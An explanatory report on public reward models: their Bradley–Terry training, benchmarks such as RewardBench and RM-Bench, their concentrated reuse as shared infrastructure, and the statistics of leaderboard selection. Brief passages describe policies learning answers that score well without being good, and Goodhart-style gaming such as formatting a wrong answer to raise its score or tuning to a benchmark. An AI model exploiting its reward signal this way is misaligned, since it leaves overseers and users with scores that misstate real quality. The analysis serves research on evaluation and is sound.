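# Top-Ranked Public Reward Models as Shared Infrastructure and a Source of Correlated Error

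## What a reward model is and how it is tested

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score meant to track how good the response is. Companies and researchers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to choose among their outputs. They use them because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a sensible refusal, has no definition that a computer could check. Anyone can download a public reward model, and leaderboards (public rankings based on a standard test) make it easy to pick one.

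Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the "policy", so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

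### Training on preference pairs

A reward model is built from a set of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The annotator can be a person or, at lower cost, another language model. Human labels are noisy. In some older sets of human preferences, annotators disagreed so often that *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) put the ceiling on accuracy at 60 to 70%.

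To build the model, developers usually copy an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have scores a and b, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

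Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, a predicted 73% chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

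For this pair the loss is 0.31. Swapping the two scores lowers the probability to 27% and raises the loss to 1.31. Keeping the original order and widening the gap from 1 to 3 raises the probability to 95% and lowers the loss to 0.05. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, so pairs in the wrong order have the most effect and correctly ordered pairs with a wide gap have very little.

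The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Training also never compares responses to different prompts, and nothing in the loss keeps scores on the same scale across prompts. This matters when a team sorts a whole dataset by score.

### Four jobs for a reward model

Reward models are used to prepare training data. In rejection sampling, a common method, a team samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and further trains the language model on only the best. Lambert reports that successful runs have used 10 to 30 responses per prompt, or more. The selection rule affects which prompts are represented in the training data. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the best response to every prompt yields one training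 example per prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall yields two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. The second rule compares scores across prompts, but Bradley–Terry training does not calibrate scores for that comparison.

A reward model can also label data instead of filtering it. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment with 8,000 prompts and 128,000 responses, in which researchers used each of nine reward models to pick a preferred response to every prompt. They then trained a separate copy of the same language model on each reward model's chosen and rejected responses. Because the reward model replaces the annotator in this setup, its mistakes become errors in the training labels.

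Best-of-N selection uses the same generate-and-score procedure when a user asks a question, without changing the language model's weights. The system samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. When N is 1, the reward model has no influence. Increasing N gives the system more responses to choose from, which helps only to the extent that the scores track quality.

In reinforcement learning the scores steer training directly. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds this can produce answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtract a penalty for drifting away from it:

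reward = score − λ × drift

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers estimate it from the policy's answers by subtracting an answer's log-probability under the frozen copy from its log-probability under the current policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a λ of 0.05 in its main PPO runs. At that value, an answer that scores 2.0 and has a log-probability of −40 under the current policy and −50 under the copy has a drift of 10, a penalty of 0.5 and a net reward of 1.5. An answer that scores only 1.8 but has a drift of 2 gets a higher net reward of 1.7.

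The remaining job is grading finished language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on this job using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The paper used each reward model's scores on the same set of answers to rank 20 language models, then compared that ranking with the one from the human votes. A reward model that is better at judging single answers can be worse at ranking language models. In LMArena's results for hard prompts, a Skywork reward model built on Gemma 2 agreed with the voters on only 56.6% of individual comparisons, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with theirs, where 1 means an identical order. Eurus-RM-7B agreed on 62.0% of comparisons, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.65. Errors on single answers can cancel out when scores are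 averaged over thousands of answers, provided that the errors do not systematically favour one language model.

A team can use one reward model for all four jobs, in which case the model that selected the training data also scores the result.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A large language model (LLM) judge also evaluates responses, but it is a general language model that receives instructions, a prompt and one or more responses. It writes out a verdict, whereas a reward model gives only a number, without reasons. Lambert reproduces typical instructions, under which the judge must weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the length and order of the responses, and finish with a code for the better answer or a tie. Changing the judge's criteria only requires editing those instructions, while changing a reward model's criteria usually requires new preference data and more training.

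An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it reads two responses. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot affect its scores. The distinction between the two is otherwise loose. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats LLM judges as a form of "generative" reward model, since developers can also train models on the judges' preferences. From here on, this report uses "evaluator" for both.

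When a program can check an answer, as with a unit test for code or a known solution in mathematics, developers can use the result as the reward instead of a reward model's score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that each of these verifiable rewards works only for its own kind of task.

### What a benchmark contains

A reward model benchmark is a collection of prompts, each with one response that the benchmark's makers consider right or better and at least one that they consider worse. The reward model scores every response. It gets a prompt right if it scores the better response above all the others, and its accuracy is the share of prompts it gets right. With K worse responses per prompt, guessing gives an accuracy of 1 / (K + 1), which is 50% when K is 1. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), this "ranking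 accuracy" is the main measure for reward models in RLHF, largely because it requires only preference labels and no access to true quality.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with real scores. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A correct one-sentence answer scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. The reward model's accuracy is 50% if the correct answer is compared with each false one separately, but it fails if all three answers are scored as one item. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of a gap, so the win by 0.01 would count as much as a win by 5.

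Six benchmarks recur in the work on public reward models. The first, RewardBench (2024), covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. It uses pairs of responses, such as working code and code with a bug. Its final score also includes a fifth section of older preference test sets, which has half the weight of each of the others.

RM-Bench tests whether style affects how well a reward model tells right answers from wrong ones. Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and "easy" accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.

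One part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains the Chatbot Arena votes. The other contains prompts with 32 answers each, all sampled from a single language model and checked by a program. This setup imitates the choice a reward model makes in best-of-N selection.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses real user queries from 49 scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness. It includes pairs of responses and lists in which one winner must outscore every loser. The lists are much harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a judge, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists. GPT-4 produced the labels, which matched those of human annotators for about three quarters of a sample of 200 pairs.

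JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one, both from the same language model, on hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to an LLM judge twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. A judge that chose at random would therefore be scored correct on about a quarter of the pairs.

RewardBench 2 (2025) tests reward models in six domains. In five of them (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and focus, which means staying on the question), each prompt has four answers, one of which is right. The sixth, Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average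 of the six domain scores. Because Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the right answer | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts in the four main sections | Pairs with human verification | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Human checks, unit tests, known solutions | 50% |
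| PPE | 16,038 pairs; 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Human votes; programs | 50% on pairs |
| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus lists | GPT-4 | 50% on pairs, a third or less on lists |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs at release | Known solutions and tests | 50% for a reward model |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Programs, LLM judges and manual checks, by domain | 25% outside Ties |

Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2, RMB and JudgeBench, with 270 further JudgeBench pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither reward models nor LLM judges lead on all of the tests. In Zhou and colleagues' table, GPT-4o came first with 0.738 overall, and the best reward model with a numerical output scored 0.712. In Malik and colleagues' table, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1, and the nearest LLM judge scored 82.1 despite being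 nine times larger. Both tables predate the current generation of general language models.

It is debatable how well these scores predict usefulness and how much leaked test data inflates them, but teams can easily choose a model by its rank. Among the five public reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the most downloaded is an earlier Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench when it was released. One team may use it to filter data, another to train a policy, and a third to grade the outcome. All three get the same score for any given answer, whether or not that score is right. What happens when many teams choose the same few top-ranked models?

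## When a public reward model becomes shared infrastructure

The answer depends on what the teams do with the scores and on whether they test the model first. A public reward model counts as shared infrastructure when it meets three conditions:

- Many separately run pipelines depend on it. Its scores decide something in each of them, such as which responses enter a training set.
- Few of the teams that run those pipelines check it for themselves.
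- A fault in it reaches all of the pipelines.

Popularity alone doesn't make a reward model shared infrastructure. Suppose 500 papers each include the same reward model as one row in a table of reward models, but nobody trains or selects anything with it. A fault in the model would affect only that row. The model fails the first condition because no pipeline depends on its scores, so the fault can't spread. It could spread if the papers treated the model's scores as the correct answers and judged everything else against them.

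Having a large audience does not make a reward model shared infrastructure either. If a company trained a chatbot with 100 million users on a single reward model, a fault in that model could harm more people than a fault in any public one. But the fault would reach them through one pipeline, and one team could find it and replace the model.

The second condition matters more for reward models than for most shared software. AI developers also rely on the same few programming libraries, but a fault in a library often stops a program or breaks a test, whereas a faulty reward model still returns a score.

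### Who depends on public reward models

Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a well-documented case. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the team trained the models to prefer better answers. The team divided its prompts into 72,698 controversial ones, whose answers depend on a person's values, and 380,537 others. For the others, it used rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs.

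The team collected 21 responses to each of these prompts, 11 from five other language models and 10 from Apertus itself. The reward model scored them all, producing about eight million scores. The team first used the scores to pick two responses per prompt for training, one that outscored all ten of Apertus's own and one that scored below the 20th percentile of those ten. The training algorithm then replaced each raw score with a percentile, the share of Apertus's ten responses that scored no higher. A response that beats all ten gets a reward of 1.0, and a response that beats only one gets 0.1.

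Percentiles avoid comparing raw scores across prompts because they depend only on the order of answers within a prompt, but they don't correct a wrong order. If the reward model scores a confident false answer above all of Apertus's own answers, the procedure can select the false answer and train on it with the maximum reward.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues justify their choice of reward model in one sentence, saying that it ranked highly on reward model benchmarks in summer 2025. They cite the model's own developers for the ranking. They took more care with the controversial prompts, where an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated responses from 1 to 9 against a charter of Swiss values. They tested the judge by having a language model make a good answer worse step by step, then comparing the judge's scores with the known order. They describe no such test of the reward model. Apertus's weights are public,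 so a team that builds on the finished model also inherits preferences learned from Skywork's scores, even if it has never downloaded a Skywork model.

Researchers also depend on these models. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2 models to steer diffusion language models towards higher-scoring text during generation. These language models start from fully masked text and fill in many words in parallel. The team chose the Skywork family because of its results on RewardBench 2. In a further experiment, they trained on the steered text and reported the result as a score from the same reward model.

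The steering experiments also used a separate judge, LMUnit. The paper's method beat an earlier one by about 33% on the Skywork score, while the LMUnit score on prompts from RewardBench 2 rose from 4.19 to 4.22. The two gains are hard to compare because a percentage gain on a reward model's scale has no fixed meaning, but the LMUnit result confirms the direction of the Skywork gain.

A reward model can have an even larger role when its scores are treated as the true quality of a language model's output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, six of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. To measure how much each language model had really improved, it used the scores of another public reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality, a practice for which it cites six earlier works. Each combination was run three times, so a fault in ArmoRM would distort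 the standard for all 156 training runs. To check for this, the researchers repeated part of the work with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in ArmoRM's place, and again with a GPT model as the judge, and found similar trends.

Download counts show how strongly use can concentrate. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* lists downloads from Hugging Face, a website that hosts public models, for the 30 days to 27 July 2026:

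| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench score | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 92.8 | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 90.5 | 42,101 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 7 billion | 87.6 | 634 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 7 billion | 83.2 | 437 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 70 billion | 95.0 | 84 |

Two models account for 99% of the downloads. The model with the best score has the fewest, probably because it has 70 billion parameters and costs far more to run. Teams seem to choose a high-ranking model from among those they can afford.

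Download counts are a rough measure of how much people depend on a model. An automated job that fetches the model on every run is counted each time, while a company that keeps its own copy is counted once. The table also covers only five models, which the researchers picked partly for their popularity, so it can't show any model's share of total use.

The Skywork family comes closest to meeting the definition. Several independent teams depend on it, and a fault in one of its models would affect every team that uses that model. Neglect is the least certain of the three conditions, because both research teams compared their results with a second evaluator, and the evidence that a team relied on rank alone comes from Apertus.

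### How far practice has moved on

Public reward models matter less at the largest AI companies, which publish little about their evaluators and appear to build most of them in-house. Since 2025, developers have also turned to other kinds of reward. They often use verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, and for open-ended tasks they can give an LLM judge a rubric (a list of criteria for checking each answer), much as the Apertus team did with its charter.

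These alternatives also have faults. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that rewards for mathematics usually check only the final answer and can misread its format, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. Teams that use the same answer checker or the same set of tests would also share its mistakes.

The downloads and the two research projects show that public reward models were still in use in 2026. But the 2026 evidence comes from research, and Apertus, the one released model described above, dates from 2025. These cases don't show that most current chatbots learned from a Skywork model.

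A few LLM judges may now have the same role. In the Apertus pipeline, Qwen3-32B sorted prompts by whether they were controversial, wrote some of the candidate responses, judged the answers to the controversial prompts, and produced the worsened answers used to test the judge. Its sorting agreed with human labels 73% of the time. A weakness in Qwen3-32B could affect all four steps, and the test might miss a weakness in judging that also affected how the model made answers worse.

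It is hard to establish how many teams rely on the same commercial judge, because requests to a commercial model leave no public download count. Faults can also spread faster than in downloaded reward models. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, but when a company changes the model behind its service, the change and any faults it introduces reach every customer at once.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

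Economists and computer scientists studied shared evaluators, mainly in hiring, before reward models became common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry about monoculture came from farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. The paper proves that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

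Their model has two firms, each of which hires one candidate from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true values. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The private rankings are independent and equally accurate, and the algorithm is more accurate than either. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total true value of the two candidates hired.

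The result needs two conditions. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the candidates that π puts first and second. The first condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

One condition is that a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, even when the other ranking has a different candidate on top. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then more often leaves the best candidate unhired.

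The proof compares what a firm gains from accuracy with what it loses by copying. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a private evaluator, the firm hiring second would prefer its own independent ranking to the remainder of its rival's list. So a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will want to use it too only if the algorithm is more accurate by some margin. At that margin, the firm does equally well with either choice. It would do better if the rival went back to a private ranking, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor, so both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm does best by adopting it whatever the other does, but both would still be better off if neither did.

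A small example shows the trap. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. A factor of 2 for the private rankings puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a factor of 2.2 for the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

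| | Rival uses private ranking | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses private ranking | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm in both columns, so both adopt it and get 2.239. If both had kept their private rankings, they would have got 2.241.

The loss here is about a tenth of one percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another three-candidate example with a loss of about 4%, and their model allows much larger losses. Later work on hiring is mostly reassuring about the size of the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can recover much of the welfare if they take their rivals into account instead of following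 the shared ranking. By contrast, *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds that firms can do much better with separate evaluators, even very noisy ones, although applicants on average get jobs they like more under monoculture.

Whether sharing causes any loss depends on the kind of error. Under the Plackett–Luce model, sharing makes no difference, because the second candidate on a shared list is exactly as good on average as a fresh choice from the remaining candidates. With two candidates, Plackett–Luce is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. But this gives users of reward models little reason to expect no loss, because Bradley–Terry describes random variation in what annotators choose, whereas a trained reward model repeats the same mistake every time it scores the same answer.

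### Which premises carry over

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on firms competing for candidates. Once one firm hires a candidate, the other must choose from those who remain. Teams that share a reward model don't compete this way, because they can train on the same response. The hiring results therefore give no reason to expect that sharing a more accurate reward model lowers average quality.

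The same numbers can be applied to a case without competition. Suppose the three candidates are responses to one prompt, and two teams each keep the response that their evaluator ranks first. With separate evaluators, each team's choice is worth 2.429 on average. With the shared, slightly better evaluator, it is worth 2.478, so both teams gain on average. But because both teams now choose the same response, the chance that both miss the best one rises from 18% to 40%, and the chance that both find it rises from 33% to 60%.

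Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study this second effect. They define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they meet, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They compare how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent:

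H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

H is 1 when joint failures are as common as chance predicts. In the example above, each team with the shared evaluator misses the best response 40% of the time. If their failures were independent, both teams would fail in 16% of cases. Instead, they always fail together, so the joint failure rate is 40% and H is 2.5. The formula doesn't require competition, and it works for responses as well as for people.

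Teams can also share only parts of an evaluator. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems with common components, such as training data or a base model, fail the same people more often. They tested this with records on credit, employment, income and health insurance. In one arm, the models for different tasks learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each model learned from a different sample of people from the same population. Sharing the records generally raised H, with some exceptions, but the error rates in the two arms were almost identical, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

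Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on the same photographs failed together more than models built on CLIP, a shared image model. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the smaller set. In the language tests, training only a new output layer and leaving the shared model unchanged gave the highest H. Two methods that changed the model itself had about the same H as each other, although one kept 99.92% of the original parameters and the other kept none. A common base model is therefore a reason to check for shared mistakes, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

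In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that these worries are often overstated. Raghavan also co-wrote the original theory. Their main reply to the charge of exclusion is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They grant that separate algorithms would get more people hired if every employer hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes extra jobs.

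This reply is weaker for reward models. Training sets don't have a fixed number of places for responses, and a team that keeps every response above a certain score is doing what Hedden and Raghavan set aside for employers. If all teams filter with the same model, a good kind of answer that it underrates can disappear from all their data, whereas some teams would probably keep it if they used different filters.

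Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the objection that several different algorithms of equal quality together contain more information than one alone and are more likely to try unfamiliar candidates. They add that one system can combine many algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt that employers could arrange this in practice. This is easier with reward models, because a team can download several and average their scores.

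That benefit depends on another assumption of the hiring model, that the private evaluators err independently. Public reward models are often built from the same base models and preference data, so a team that switches to the runner-up may keep many of the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the general problem of how far training can reduce the joint errors of predictors that are each accurate.

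### The case for sharing

Shared reward models save a lot of money and work. The Apertus team did not have to collect 26 million preference pairs or train an evaluator, work that a smaller group could hardly have done. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general, where researchers have long shared datasets, software and models. BERT, an early language model, had 24 million downloads in one month of 2022 and improved a wide range of systems built on it. Without a public reward model, a team might train a worse one or use none, so the alternative to sharing is not necessarily an independent model of equal quality.

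A common reward model also makes results easier to compare, since different reward models score on different scales. Readers can compare the rewards reported in two papers if both used the same version of the model and the same prompts. But they can't tell from those rewards whether an improvement is real or comes from exploiting the model's faults.

Popular reward models also attract scrutiny that few researchers would give an evaluator used by only one team. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examined five models closely, chosen partly because people used them, and found that leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favor stereotypes about gender and profession. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm can also make discrimination easier to detect, because outcomes follow directly from its ranking instead of from the interaction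 of many algorithms.

Scrutiny protects users only if they act on it. Skywork's second generation was available by summer 2025, but the older model in the table above was still downloaded 77,305 times in one month a year later. Some of those users may need the old version to compare their results with earlier ones, but keeping it also keeps its faults in use after researchers have described them.

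## What a leaderboard rank tells a user

A team that downloads the top-ranked reward model assumes that the published score is accurate, that it is still reliable after being picked as the highest of many, and that a higher score means better results in the team's own work. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. For example, a benchmark could measure accuracy without error and still rank models by a skill the team doesn't need.

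### How accurate a single score is

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of prompts. If a reward model picks the right response for a share p of all prompts of some kind, its score on n independent prompts has a standard error (a typical distance from the true value) of

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that is truly 80% accurate, the standard error on RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts is 0.93 percentage points, so the score falls within about 1.8 points of 80% in 95% of cases. The real margin is somewhat wider because a few lucky answers in a small domain such as Ties have a large effect on the total. If the model is 80% accurate in every domain, the standard error rises to about 1.1 points.

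A score can also depend on who runs the test. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) re-ran seven models on RewardBench or RewardBench 2 and came within 1.0 point of the published score in all twelve comparisons. The gap was larger for ArmoRM's combined output, which scored 4.8 points below its published RewardBench 2 result. Re-running a test can expose differences in software, but it can't expose contamination, because contamination raises the score in every run.

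### The winner's curse

Choosing the model with the highest score adds another error, because that score is more likely to be an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most.

Suppose that 100 reward models are all exactly 80% accurate and that each takes a test of 1,865 independent items. Their scores scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

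expected excess of the top score ≈ 2.51 × 0.93 ≈ 2.3 points

The leaderboard would show a winner at about 82.3%, even though that model is no better than the one in last place. On a test of only 154 items, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, and the winner would look about 8 points better than it is. The instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts, so a user who picks a model for its lead in that domain risks a much larger error than one who uses the overall score.

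Real reward models differ in ability, so the winner's curse is smaller when the leader really is far ahead and matters most where many models are close together. In Malik and colleagues' table, the models in places 8 to 15 score between 76.7 and 75.3. That spread is little more than one standard error, so their order is almost meaningless. The 7.4-point gap between first and eighth place is too large to be explained by this kind of luck.

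A team can remove the error by testing the winner on new prompts, because luck on the old ones doesn't carry over.

### Repeated use of the same test

The calculation above assumes that nobody learned from earlier results. In practice, developers test a model, change it in response to the score, and test again. Over many rounds, they can fit the model to the particular items in the test, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

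*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a leaderboard score without any skill at the task. The attacker submits random answers, keeps every submission that scores above 50%, and combines the kept ones by majority vote. On a test of 2,985 pairs, the size of RewardBench, about 500 of 1,000 random submissions would score above 50% by luck, and on average these would be right on 50.7% of the pairs. A majority vote among the 500 combines their small advantages and scores about 63% on the test, though it would still score 50% on new pairs.

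Blum and Hardt propose that a leaderboard publish a new score only when it beats the submitter's previous best by a clear margin, so that submitters can't use small, lucky gains to guide their next attempt. This requires a secret test set, so it wouldn't work for RewardBench, which anyone can download and run privately as often as they like.

Leaderboards have nevertheless held up better than such attacks would suggest. Mania and colleagues offer an explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). They found that models built for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, agreed with one another far more than their accuracy alone implied. They also proved that such similarity limits overfitting to the test set, because a hundred near-copies of one model have fewer chances of a lucky score than a hundred independent models.

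The winner's curse shrinks in the same way. If any two models' results on an item have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 2.3 points in the example to 1.6. Many public reward models are closely related, so the winner's curse probably distorts their leaderboards less than it would if the models were independent.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

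Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people select or optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high value also chooses favourable noise. The winner's curse is a case of this. Best-of-N selection has it too. If true quality and the reward model's errors vary by the same amount, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better.
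- Extremal: the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Annotators may prefer 300-word answers to 50-word ones, and a reward model that learns from those pairs to favour length may also give a high score to 5,000 rambling words.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Careful answers often have headings, so a reward model may come to favour headings. Adding them to a wrong answer raises its score and leaves it wrong.
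- Adversarial: somebody with a different goal exploits the measure. A developer who wants first place can collect training data that resembles the benchmark, and the score will rise more than the model's general ability.

All four can occur when a user picks a reward model from a leaderboard, and again when that reward model is used to select a language model's answers or to train on them.

Malik and colleagues saw a possible case of the adversarial kind in the first RewardBench and called it "metric capture". They compared scores on the old and new benchmarks for public reward models by other developers and for 120 models they had trained themselves without aiming at either leaderboard. The two scores agreed less closely for the public models, as one would expect if other developers had chosen data and settings that suited the first benchmark specifically.

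The evidence is only suggestive. Malik and colleagues trained all their own models with the same code and a few datasets, so fewer things could make those models behave differently on two tests. The large drop in scores from one benchmark to the next is not proof either. INF-ORM-70B scores 95.0 on RewardBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2, but part of that drop comes from the format, because a model that beats each wrong answer 95% of the time would beat three independent ones together only 86% of the time.

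### Rank and best-of-N selection

The best evidence in favour of leaderboard ranks comes from best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open language model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, they graded the responses that the model scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with its average result on the seven tests.

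The factuality domain was the best single predictor. The mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well, so for a user with a narrow purpose, the domain scores are worth checking alongside the total, though they have larger error. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests directly required those skills.

The experiment included very bad reward models, which are easy to tell from good ones and so make the link look stronger than a typical user will find it. Malik and colleagues published individual results for 17 of their reward models, three of them deliberately weak. Among the other 14, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the best-of-16 result is 0.66.

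The experiment also used a weak language model. The researchers tried stronger ones, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the results to separate good reward models from bad. A team with a strong language model may gain little from a higher-ranked reward model on tasks of this difficulty, and the experiment can't show whether rank would matter on harder ones.

A benchmark's measure of success also has to match the choice that the evaluator will make. Developers often validate LLM judges by the correlation between their scores and true quality over a whole dataset. A small example shows how misleading this can be:

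| Response | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2, response B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correlation over the four responses is 0.96, yet the judge scores the worse response higher for both prompts. The correlation is high because the judge gives higher scores to the prompt with better answers, but best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt.

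Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the highest-scoring response achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

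Much of the loss came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of comparisons. When the judge chose between two responses by comparing them directly, its share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. This advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four responses.

Reward models rarely produce ties, and the usual benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so neither problem applies to them directly. Landesberg's other result does apply. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good responses apart. Easy wrong answers in a reward model benchmark would inflate its entrants' scores in the same way. Best-of-N selection mostly involves a language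 model's natural mistakes, and Malik and colleagues found when building their factuality domain that reward models had more trouble with these than with mistakes the model was instructed to make.

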